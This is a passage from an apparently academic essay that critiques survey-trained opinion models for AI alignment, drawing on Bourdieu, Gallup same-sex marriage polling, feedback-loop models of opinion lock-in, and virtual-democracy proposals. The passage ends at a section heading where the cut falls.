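A survey-trained model might do better, since its training data can include real results for each wording. The average errors that Suh and colleagues report don't show whether SubPOP's models do, because a model that predicted 45% for both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" would have an ordinary-looking average error while missing the wording effect. A direct test would hold out both versions of some split-ballot questions and compare the predicted difference between them with the real one.

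### Bourdieu's objections to polls

In a 1972 lecture published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objected to three assumptions behind every poll: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He gave little weight to the usual complaint about unrepresentative samples, and he thought polls could be useful to social scientists who treated them carefully.

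His evidence against the first assumption came from people who didn't answer. In French polls, women gave no reply more often than men, and the gap widened as the questions became more political. Less educated people gave no reply more often than educated people on questions that required knowledge, but social classes differed little on moral questions, such as whether parents should punish children.

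Pollsters often leave out people who give no reply. Bourdieu's example is a poll on the government in which 20% are in favour, 50% are against and 30% give no reply. Without the last group, the result becomes 29% in favour and 71% against, which treats people with no opinion as if they would have divided like everyone else.

SubPOP keeps "refused" as an answer, which avoids this error. But refusals are a poor measure of how many people have no opinion. In Pew's same-sex marriage question, the four answers add up to about 98% for all adults and 95% for those with no more than a high school diploma, leaving about 2% and 5% who gave none. Bourdieu would expect the share to be higher in the less educated group, but both shares are small. When interviewers in January 1980 offered people the option of saying they hadn't thought about the issue, 9% took it or were otherwise unsure on Russia, and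 17% on the level of government services. Different topics may account for part of the difference, but people without a view tend to pick an answer if the form gives them no other way to reply, and an opinion model trained on such forms learns those answers as opinions.

Bourdieu's second objection was to counting every opinion equally. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, apply his later work on power within professions and institutions to distributional pluralism. They warn that copying a population's distribution of views can reproduce the inequalities that shaped those views. They suggest weighting perspectives by expertise, equity or institutional role as well as by how common they are, and telling users which populations and datasets contributed to an answer.

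Disclosing the sources would be useful in any system, but the weighting gives up much of the appeal of a representative survey, which has some claim to speak for the public because it counts people equally. If a developer gives experts more weight, the result depends on whom the developer regards as an expert. Ratto and colleagues accept that such weights are policy choices that statistics cannot settle, and their paper proposes a design but does not test it.

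The third objection applies most directly to opinion models. In French polling institutes' files, Bourdieu and his colleagues found more than 200 questions on education from the years after the May 1968 protests, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters had often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum or teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concluded that polls cover what concerns people in power. SubPOP's training questions likewise reflect what Pew chose to ask.

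Bourdieu adds that people can understand the same question differently. When asked about "structured" and "non-structured" education, some people see a political question and others a moral one about how adults should treat children. If an opinion model predicts that 60% of graduates and 40% of other people favour non-structured education, part of the gap may come from the two groups interpreting the question differently, which the percentages alone would not show.

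The lecture is more than fifty years old and gives few figures, so it is better evidence of how polls can mislead than of how often they do. Its first objection has the firmest support, because pollsters can measure the problem by offering respondents a "no opinion" option.

### Averaging many questions

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder gave the best reply to the charge that people have no real opinions in a 2008 paper. They averaged each person's answers to many survey questions on the same broad issue, such as government involvement in the economy. The averages were stable over time, and they became more stable as more questions were included. With enough questions, they were nearly as stable as party identification, which is among the most stable political attitudes.

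If the errors in different answers are unrelated, a standard formula gives the correlation between two measurements made with *k* questions each:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation for a single question. With a value of 0.30, which matches Converse's 13 in 20 when opinion divides evenly, the results are:

| Questions averaged | Correlation between two interviews |
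|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people answer at random, because averaging coin tosses only gives a more precise 50%. But it doesn't show that Achen was right and Zaller and Feldman were wrong. Someone who answers ten questions about the economy thinks of many more considerations than someone who answers one, so their average answer should be stable even if they have no fixed attitude on any of the ten.

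Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the questions share. If all ten questions used the word "welfare", the average would be a stable measure of how people react to that word.

Scales pose a further problem for an assistant. Users ask about particular things, such as whether their city should cap rents, and a person's position on government's role in the economy does not determine their view on rent caps. People may hold stable general positions but answer particular questions inconsistently.

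### What the opinion model cannot tell apart

An even split in a poll can come from very different publics:

| Public | Say "yes" in one poll | Take the same side in the next |
|---|---|---|
| Half always say yes and half always say no | 50% | 100% |
| Half say yes 77.4% of the time and half say yes 22.6% of the time | 50% | 65% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

A model trained on one round of answers gets the same 50/50 target from all three publics, but a developer should probably treat them differently. The first public disagrees deeply, so an assistant that took one side would offend half of it. The third doesn't care, so an assistant that matched its answers would be copying noise.

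On Zaller and Feldman's account, the variation is useful information. If a group's support runs from 37% to 73% depending on the previous question, many of its members can see reasons on both sides, and the experiment has identified a reason that changes their answers. An assistant could pass such reasons on to the user. This account therefore suits an Overton-pluralistic assistant, which sets out the range of views, better than one that matches the share of people who hold each view.

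Converse's results give some idea of which shares are most trustworthy. Party identification was by far the most stable thing he measured. Among policy questions, answers were most stable on those about identifiable people, such as school desegregation, with guaranteed jobs close behind. Answers on foreign aid and the government's role in housing were among the least stable. The same-sex marriage question is about an identifiable group, so its shares are probably more trustworthy than those for most of the policy details a developer might ask a model about.

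### Better training data

Pollsters could collect data that would let an opinion model make some of these distinctions.

A model trained on multi-item scales would learn how people are distributed along a dimension, such as support for government intervention, instead of how they answer one question. Researchers would need each respondent's full set of answers to compute this distribution, because the percentages for ten separate questions don't show whether the same people gave the liberal answer every time. The model's predictions would be less noisy but also less specific.

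Training on several question wordings would let a developer give the model five versions of a question and compare its predictions. If predicted support stayed between 58% and 63%, a figure in that range would be a reasonable target. If it ranged from 25% to 65%, the developer would know that no single figure described the public. The training would require many split-ballot results, and the prompt would also have to include the preceding questions for the model to learn order effects like the one with the reporters.

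Pollsters can also measure how strongly people hold their opinions, by asking how important an issue is to them or how certain they are, and by offering a "haven't thought about it" option. The model could then predict, for example, that 15% are firmly in favour, 15% are firmly against and 70% have no settled view. A developer might decide to match the public only on issues where most people have a settled view. But people's reports of how strongly they feel are also survey answers, so they are open to the same doubts, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

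None of these changes would meet Bourdieu's third objection, since pollsters would still choose the topics.

### What people think after deliberation

Another response is to ask people for their opinions after they have had a chance to form them. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample and then invite its members to spend a few days on the subject. Participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts from different sides. They then answer the same questions again.

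In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls on how to meet future demand. The share of participants willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than 80%. An opinion model trained on ordinary polls would have learned the first figure, and an assistant that matched it would have described the public as evenly divided on something most people supported once they had considered it.

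If people's answers depend on the considerations they have in mind, a participant who has heard most of the arguments should give a more stable answer than someone who has thought of one in a few seconds. Zaller and Feldman found some support for this in their 1987 data, where answers changed unusually little between interviews. They suspected that discussing the issues had helped keep participants' answers stable, as had the gap of only a month between interviews.

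The results of deliberation also depend on how the issue is presented, because organisers choose the briefing material and the experts. A different briefing might have stressed the cost of renewable energy and produced a smaller change. Deliberative polls also provide far too little data, because each one usually covers a single subject. Researchers could fine-tune a survey-trained model on the existing before-and-after results to predict how opinion would change, but it would have to extrapolate from very few topics. Participants' final views also no longer match those of the wider public, most of whom never attended. A developer would have to argue that the assistant should reflect what people would think after reflection rather than what they think now.

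### Learning from what people do

In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) train language models on behaviour instead of stated opinions, on the grounds that people's actions are generally consistent with their opinions. They also point out that behavioural data is plentiful while survey response rates are falling.

Their data comes from 1.47 million advertisements in the public library of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The library lists each advertisement's share of views by state, age group and gender. The researchers divided these shares by each group's share of the American population in the 2020 census, so that large groups would not look more interested than small ones just because of their size. For example, California received 16% of the views of one Adobe advertisement, but after the adjustment smaller states such as Utah and Oregon also ranked high.

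They turned the advertisements into about 50 million training examples. In some, the model reads an advertisement and predicts which state, gender or age group it appealed to most. In others, it writes an advertisement for a given audience, adapts an existing one for a different audience, or rewrites a weak advertisement to resemble a more successful one from the same brand.

The researchers compared pairs of groups to check whether behaviour reflects opinion. Regions that responded to similar advertisements also gave similar answers to Pew's surveys, with a correlation of 0.87 across pairs. The correlation was 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender.

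The trained models also matched survey answers slightly better than the chat models they started from. On OpinionQA, the score for matching the American public rose from 86.2 to 88.4 out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 88.8 to 90.0 for the 70-billion-parameter one. On Pew surveys conducted after the largest model's training data ended, the score rose only from 84.9 to 85.2.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues say their models beat ones trained on carefully curated opinion data. But the other trained models in their results table used CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit. The table includes no model trained on survey shares, so it doesn't show whether advertisements are a better source than polls.

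The data may also be a poor record of people's actions. A view means that Meta showed someone the advertisement, and the researchers acknowledge that advertisers' targeting affects who sees it. Dividing by census shares corrects for the size of a group but not for targeting. If a cosmetics company pays to reach young women, they will appear to be interested in cosmetics whether or not they are. A model trained on such data may learn marketers' assumptions about a group along with the group's actual tastes. Even when people make a real choice, such as clicking, they might not defend it on reflection.

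The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. They show that groups who see similar advertisements hold similar opinions overall, but not that a group's advertisements reveal its view on a particular question.

Finally, the researchers judge their models mostly by agreement with surveys. If survey answers are shallow, this agreement can't show that behaviour reveals deeper views. Where people's actions conflict with their answers, a model that had learned from their actions would score worse for predicting those actions correctly. A fairer test would compare how well a model trained on behaviour and one trained on polls predict a choice with real consequences that neither has seen, such as the result of a referendum.

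## The objection that matching present opinion entrenches present majorities

A survey records what people thought when they answered it, but an assistant trained to match the results would keep giving users those opinions for as long as it was in use. Critics say this would entrench present majorities. Their objection combines three complaints: the data go out of date, the majority gains an advantage, and what people believe doesn't settle what is true or right. Newer data would address the first complaint but not the third, so each needs its own evidence.

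### How quickly a target goes out of date

Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. Support rose from 27% in March 1996 to 40% in May 2009 and 70% in May 2021. It peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and had fallen to 65% by May 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

On a two-answer question, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the shares choosing the same answer. Ignoring the few people with no opinion, a developer can therefore calculate the error from dated data by subtracting one poll's share in the series from another's. The table assumes an opinion model that reproduced the earlier poll perfectly.

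| Group | Share in favour when polled | Share in favour when used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 27% (1996) | 40% (2009) | 0.13 |
| All adults | 40% (2009) | 70% (2021) | 0.30 |
| All adults | 71% (2022) | 65% (2026) | 0.06 |
| Republicans | 55% (2022) | 37% (2026) | 0.18 |
| Democrats | 87% (2022) | 87% (2026) | 0 |

The error of 0.30 is about three times SubPOP's average error. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that the recent change, which looks small for the whole public, happened mostly among Republicans. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in 2026, probably including only about 300 Republicans, but an 18-point fall is still well beyond sampling error. An opinion model trained on the 2022 figures would be right about Democrats and badly wrong about Republicans. If testers used it to check an assistant that matched Republicans' current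 views, they would report an 18-point bias that did not exist.

Some of the change in any long series of polls can come from the questionnaire rather than from public opinion. Gallup used to ask about marriages "between homosexuals". In a split-ballot test in May 2006, support for same-sex marriage was 39% with the old wording and 42% with the new one, a difference that chance could explain. Question order seems to have mattered more. Support was 33% in March 2004 and 32% in July, when no questions about gay rights came first, but 42% in May, when such questions did. A developer who combined those polls would see support rise and fall back within five months.

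Opinion on same-sex marriage has also changed unusually fast. Support rose by 2.5 points a year between 2009 and 2021, and at that pace a target takes four years to drift by 0.10. On many other questions, the same drift would take much longer.

SubPOP's training data are already old enough for this to matter. Suh and colleagues say their training surveys are waves 61 to 132 of Pew's panel, but their table of topics covers only waves 68 to 131. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets*, the wider range ran from February 2020 to August 2023 and the narrower one from June 2020 to July 2023. Either way, the newest survey was more than three years old by October 2026.

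In the SubPOP tests, Suh and colleagues evaluated their models only on opinion from the same period as the training data or from a few years before it. Of the 14 surveys behind the OpinionQA test, 12 took place between April 2017 and September 2019 and the other two in 2021. The General Social Survey questions come from the 2022 edition. The average error they report therefore doesn't account for future change, which they leave as an open question. Their prompts name a group and a question but no date, so if Pew asked the same question in 2020 and 2023 and got different answers, training would push the model towards an average of the two.

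### From one survey to the next

An assistant that matches current opinion could slow changes in public opinion. Pollsters record current opinion, the assistant repeats it, some users adopt what they hear, and the next survey records their answers as the public's own view. This worry is more serious than dated data alone, which would do limited harm if public opinion changed regardless of the assistant.

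The objection assumes that users adopt the assistant's opinions, and this has some experimental support. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Unlike those systems, which pushed everyone in one direction, an assistant that matched the public would push different users in different directions.

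Suppose that 60% of the public supports a policy, and that each year 5% of people adopt whatever opinion the assistant gives them. If the assistant always gives the majority's answer, support rises to 0.95 × 60% + 5% = 62% after a year and to 76% after ten. If it instead gives each answer in the proportion found by the last survey, support stays at 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 60% = 60%. Matching therefore doesn't make a majority grow, but it does work against change in any direction, because an assistant that still gives the old proportions returns some people to their earlier view after events or arguments change their minds.

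Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model this kind of drag. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a record of the user's values, and four things change those values: chance, the user's neighbours, a changing social environment, and the assistant, which pulls the user towards its record. If the environment moves at a steady speed *v*, a single user ends up behind it by

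$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

where *w* is how quickly the user adapts to the environment, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record. Without an assistant, *α* is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*. At the default settings of the simulation, *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated its record ten times more slowly, the lag would be 11 times as long as without it. An assistant that never updated would leave the user ever further behind.

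Tomašev and colleagues then let the environment respond to the users, as laws and institutions respond to public opinion. If institutions follow opinion as quickly as people adapt to institutions, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Adding the default assistant reduces this to a third. They call the effect "double stagnation".

These results assume that the assistant slows change by pulling people towards the past, and critics of opinion matching should defend that assumption before relying on it. Because it is built into the equations, the model can estimate how the slowing varies but can't show that it exists. The assistants in the model also learn each user's own values, not a population's survey shares. Finally, the model assumes that some set of values best fits current conditions and counts any distance from it as a loss. To apply this to same-sex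 marriage, somebody would have to decide whether the American public was better adapted at 71% support or at 65%.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the loop between people and language models can fix a whole population on a false belief. In its mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity using their own noisy measurements and an estimate from an AI, which the AI forms from everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own.

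If there are *N* participants including the AI, the AI gives each person's estimate a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight *λ*₂, the population settles on a wrong value when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which a piece of evidence grows on one trip from the people to the AI and back. When it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while real measurements add only a steady amount, so errors in the earliest measurements become beliefs that later evidence can't change. When it is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 push it above 1. Qiu and colleagues add that lock-in is still not automatic in a huge population, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight.

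The model better describes an assistant that blends everyone's views into a single confident answer than one whose answers match survey shares, because the matched assistant would give some users the minority's view. The model is also about beliefs that have a correct answer, and opinions on marriage or taxes may not have one.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the process in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The opinions covered four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four subjects they converged near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme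 Court, they began divided around the middle, with no majority to entrench, and after 200 rounds stood at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since one model played every part, its own leanings may explain some of the convergence.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts users mentioned, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, diversity should turn downwards when OpenAI replaces a model with a version trained on newer human data.

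| Test on moral, political and religious concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downwards each time |
| Effect of version changes on the heaviest 1% of users | Downwards, but short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07) |

The opposite trends for the two models count against a simple decline in diversity. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They concede that other changes over the same period could explain the drops, that they don't know why the drops occurred, and that only randomised experiments on people could settle the question. Even a firm result would concern the range of subjects users wrote about, which is quite different from the opinions they held. The models also weren't trained to match survey shares.

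The closest precedent is research on recommendation algorithms. Qiu and colleagues cite some experiments that found echo chambers and others that did not, and report that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. This kind of feedback is plausible enough to monitor, but nobody has measured how strongly an assistant matched to a public's opinions would reinforce them.

### Whether proportional shares protect minorities

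Defenders of distributional pluralism can reply that matching treats minorities better than the usual alternatives. A model trained on each group's most common answer never expresses minority views, and one given ordinary preference training rarely does, because the training teaches it to give a modest majority's answer almost every time. Since 37% of Republicans support same-sex marriage, a matched assistant would express that view in 37% of the conversations where it spoke for Republicans.

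Matching also copes better with dated data. In 2022, most Republicans favoured recognition, and by 2026 most opposed it. A target based on the most common answer would have flipped from always "valid" to always "not valid" after an 18-point change. The most common answer among the general public also flipped between May 2010, when 44% were in favour, and May 2011, when 53% were. By December 2011 the public was split 48% to 48%, so there was no most common answer to train on.

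One reply is that matching present opinions in proportion still reproduces the status quo. In 1996, 68% of Americans told Gallup that same-sex marriages should not be valid, and an assistant matched to that poll would have said so to about two users in three. Gay people were a small part of the sample, and many other respondents had grown up when the law and most institutions condemned homosexuality. The assistant would have perpetuated the attitudes of that period, as Ratto and colleagues warn.

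Matching the population's opinions also gives people a question hardly affects the same weight as those it affects most. A group might make up 2% of the population and agree unanimously on a matter that concerns only its members, while everyone else takes the opposite view. The assistant would then give the group's position in 2% of conversations, which is proportional, but the group might reasonably say it had been outvoted.

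A defender could answer that any method reflects history, because the same institutions have also shaped the hired raters and developers who would otherwise influence an assistant. This is a fair point about the choice of raters, but it doesn't show that an assistant should have opinions on such questions at all. In 1996, an assistant that set out the arguments for recognition would have exposed every user to the view that later prevailed, whereas one matched to public opinion would have given that view to about one in four.

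Entrenchment does not always favour conservatives. An assistant still matched to 2022 opinion would now support same-sex marriage more than the public does. People who dislike the 1996 figures on same-sex marriage also have the benefit of hindsight. In May 2026, 38% of Americans told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally acceptable and 57% that it is morally wrong, compared with 46% and 51% in 2021. Nobody can tell from these figures whether later generations will see the change as a correction or a mistake.

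### One question of fact and one of rights

Even if the opinion shares were up to date and gave minorities their full weight, they would measure only what people believe. Whether an assistant should repeat a belief depends partly on what the question is about.

SubPOP's question about women losing jobs to equally or less qualified men is factual. Economists can investigate it by sending employers matched applications or studying promotion records. The public's answers show what people think happens, and respondents' own experience at work gives those answers some value as evidence, but they can't override a good study. An assistant that sampled its answers in proportion to the survey responses would tell some users that such discrimination is very likely and others that it is very unlikely, so at least one of these groups would be misinformed.

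The average of many people's guesses on a question of fact is often more accurate than a typical guess, which is a reasonable argument for trusting crowds. But averaging works only if people's errors are largely independent. If respondents got their impressions from the same assistant, the survey counts that assistant's mistakes many times over, which is the double-counting in Qiu and colleagues' model. On questions of fact, then, the assistant should follow the evidence, admit where it is weak, and report the public's belief only as a belief.

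Gallup's marriage question is about what the law should allow a minority to do, and neither a study nor a poll can settle it. If majority support made recognition right, it would have been wrong in 2010, right in May 2011 and neither right nor wrong that December. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that every state must recognise same-sex marriages, support was 60%, according to Gallup's *Record-High 70% in U.S. Support Same-Sex Marriage* (2021). People who defended the ruling as a matter of rights would also have defended it in 1996, when support was 27%.

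Moral disagreements call for a different rule from factual ones, because the assistant has no evidence to report that would settle them. It can state the law, which is a fact, and set out the moral arguments on each side. The share of people holding each view should not affect how it treats users. About a third of Americans think same-sex marriages should not be valid, but it would be indefensible for an assistant to represent them by refusing to help one in three same-sex couples plan a wedding. Ratto and colleagues likewise hold that pluralistic systems need explicit limits, including some based on rights, on which perspectives they act on.

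People disagree about what counts as a right. Many of the 32% who oppose recognition would deny that it is a matter of rights, and both sides of the abortion debate claim a right. A developer who exempted questions of rights from matching would have to decide which questions those were, and could bring in a political view by treating it as a matter of rights.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel offered a way to approach this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage might accept that an assistant should help every user equally, if only because they would want the same treatment from an assistant whose developers disagreed with them. An opinion model could predict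 how many people would say they accept such a principle. But a quick answer to a poll is not endorsement on reflection, so the prediction would be a poor substitute for asking people to consider and debate the principle.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for dated data is to collect more. Pew has published about 35 surveys since the last one in SubPOP's range, up to spring 2025, so a developer could already bring the training data forward by more than a year and a half. If opinion moves by *v* points a year, new data arrive every *T* years and each batch is *d* years old on arrival, the average error from age alone is

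$$v\left(d + \frac{T}{2}\right)$$

If opinion moved 2.5 points a year, as it did on same-sex marriage, and updates had a six-month delay, this error would average 2.5 points with yearly updates and 6.25 points with updates every four years.

Refreshing the data doesn't break the feedback loop, however, and the two mathematical models give different results on whether it helps. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, an AI that updates faster slows change less, though they warn that very rapid adjustment may make the system swing back and forth. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the more heavily an AI learns from people it has already influenced, the closer the population comes to lock-in. The first result concerns the speed of updating and the second the weight given to new data, so a developer could update often while giving each update little weight. Pollsters could also ask respondents how much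 they use AI assistants and compare the opinions of heavy users with those of similar people who use them rarely. In both models, lock-in weakens as the assistant's influence on people falls, which favours an assistant that reports opinions over one that adopts them.

Another remedy is to forecast where opinion is going. A straight line through Gallup's results for March 1996 (27%) and May 2011 (53%) would have correctly predicted 70% for May 2021. For May 2026, it would have predicted 79%, which was 14 points too high, while assuming no change from 2021 would have been off by five. The success in 2021 was also partly luck, because a line from March 1996 to Gallup's next poll, in December 2011, would have predicted 61%.

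There is still an ethical argument for looking ahead. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values will change should choose by weighing the values of their past, present and future selves. A system that learns only from the past gives future values no weight. But training an assistant on the opinions people are expected to hold in 2035 would encourage those opinions, which might help make the forecast come true.

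Developers could instead set the target deliberately, as Yao and colleagues' training method allows. They could raise the share of a view that past exclusion had suppressed, or represent each side of a moral dispute equally. Ratto and colleagues suggest corrective weights, simulations of alternative distributions, and letting users choose which population they want to hear from. Letting users choose seems the least presumptuous of these, though it would help only those who knew they could.

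A target chosen deliberately, rather than by matching present opinion, also risks entrenching particular views. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, adding values fixed by a developer pulled all users towards the centre and reduced the differences between groups, even when users had no influence on one another. A developer's list of principles can also go out of date, with no annual poll to show by how much. Deciding who has the authority to set such a target depends more on consultation than on data.

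The most modest remedy is to leave some questions out of the matching. The opinion model could still train on them, since answers about discrimination or marriage help it learn how groups differ. The developer would exclude them only from the assistant's target, and the assistant would instead answer questions of fact from the evidence and questions of rights from a policy that the developer states openly. A developer could sort several thousand survey questions this way, but many of them fit more than one category. "Should the government do more to reduce discrimination in hiring?" depends on how much discrimination there is, what people are owed and how much they are willing to pay. An assistant could answer the factual part from research, present the moral part as disputed, and use the survey only to report the share of people who currently say yes.

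## The objection that a predicted public cannot replace a consulted one

An opinion model can predict the public's answer to a question without anyone asking the public. Even if every prediction matched what a new survey would find, a critic could still object that people had not agreed to anything, given their reasons or had a chance to reconsider. Better data would partly answer the objections about wording and dated polls, but not this one.

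The problem is older than survey-trained models, because researchers had already proposed letting models of people vote in their place.

### Models that vote for people

Computer scientists call this approach virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied it to a self-driving car whose brakes fail when every option will kill someone. Since philosophers disagree about the right principles, they argued, the car could do what society would choose. Their method has four steps:

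1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's answers to build a model of that person's preferences.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge 13 such dilemmas per session. It had recorded 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, covering whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as girls, female doctors and dogs.

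Each person's model is a list of weights $\beta_i$ on these numbers. The probability that person *i* prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The combined model averages everyone's weights, and the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, every common voting rule would accept that outcome as a winner, so the designers don't have to choose a rule.

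Averaging voters' weights can produce a choice that most of them oppose. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that one spares the pedestrians, and that two voters give sparing them a weight of +1 while a third gives it −2.5. The voters' separate models choose to spare the pedestrians with probabilities of 84%, 84% and about 1%, an average of 56%. But the average weight is −0.17, so the combined model favors the outcome in which the pedestrians die. Such reversals seem rare in practice. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the combined model chose the same outcome as a vote among the separate models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

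That test compares models with other models. Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not check the system against what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. Each person made only about 14 choices on average, from which the researchers had to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, models built from 30 choices per person picked the right winner 74.6% of the time. The researchers expect much of the noise to cancel when they combine the models. They concede that users may have been badly informed or hurried, and that gender and profession arguably shouldn't decide who lives. The participants also chose to visit the website, rather than being sampled from a population.

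Feffer and colleagues (2023), cited in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024), also criticize virtual democracy for giving majority opinion too much weight. If 51% of voters always agree and the most popular option always wins, the other 49% lose every time. Chandak and colleagues propose rules under which a fifth of the voters, if they always agree, get their way in at least a fifth of the decisions. They trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and gave each model a vote. Where countries disagreed, the rules distributed satisfaction more equally than a single model trained on all the countries together. The rules make the counting of predicted votes fairer, but people still don't cast the votes themselves.

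Two other projects show that the strength of the objection depends heavily on whom the models represent. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which of several hundred organisations should receive donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. In a kidney-exchange project, Freedman and colleagues had 289 online workers compare eight simplified types of patient, and used the answers only to break ties between plans that matched equal numbers of patients with donors. The food project is harder to object to because the people it modelled took part directly and had a stake in the decisions.

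### Models that speak for people

Language models can write options as well as choose between them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion policy and had GPT-4o condense these into five statements. Their method looks for a statement that 20 participants would all rate highly, assigns it to the 20 who would like it most, and repeats with the remaining participants. GPT-4o writes the statements and predicts the ratings.

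If the predictions were perfect, the method would guarantee a kind of proportional representation. Whenever 20 people would all rate some possible statement "very well" or higher, at least one of them would get a statement they rated that highly. In practice, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, so Fish and colleagues showed the statements to a new sample of 100 US residents. Of these, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". People therefore supplied the opinions the model worked from and judged the result.

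In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used language models to replace part of what participants do in a group discussion. Their data came from 2,290 people in Britain who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned the models to write only the critiques, and tested them on new people and questions.

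"Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making" counts a model as a good representative if the process ends in a statement that the participants would value as much as the one they would have reached with the real person, even if the model doesn't say what that person would have said. With critiques from the fine-tuned models, the estimated value of the final statement fell little or not at all, whether the models replaced one participant or the whole group. Models without fine-tuning lowered it significantly. But another model estimated these values, and the researchers did not ask any participants whether they felt represented.

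One participant had written that some wealth tax should be mandatory but that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances of the issue. The larger one warned that people might leave and added that the gap would then widen, a reason the participant's critique didn't include. Jarrett and colleagues also observed that the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. If representation is defined only by results, anyone could represent a person whom the process was going to ignore. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the representatives for simulation and don't advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

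Of these proposals, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is the closest to a survey-trained opinion model. It uses 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on some participants' choices and personal traits, then had them predict other participants' choices. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

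They then tested whether predictions could improve a small sample. They measured how often participants chose each policy when it was offered, and compared a sample's results with those of all 267 people. The results from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation between policies. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

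Gudiño and colleagues make clear that the population in this test is the 267 volunteers, not Brazil. The original sample was also tiny, which left a lot of room for improvement. The models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than other people, and a model's answer could change with the order of the two policies. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready for full use in such a system.

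### Why a correct prediction may not be enough

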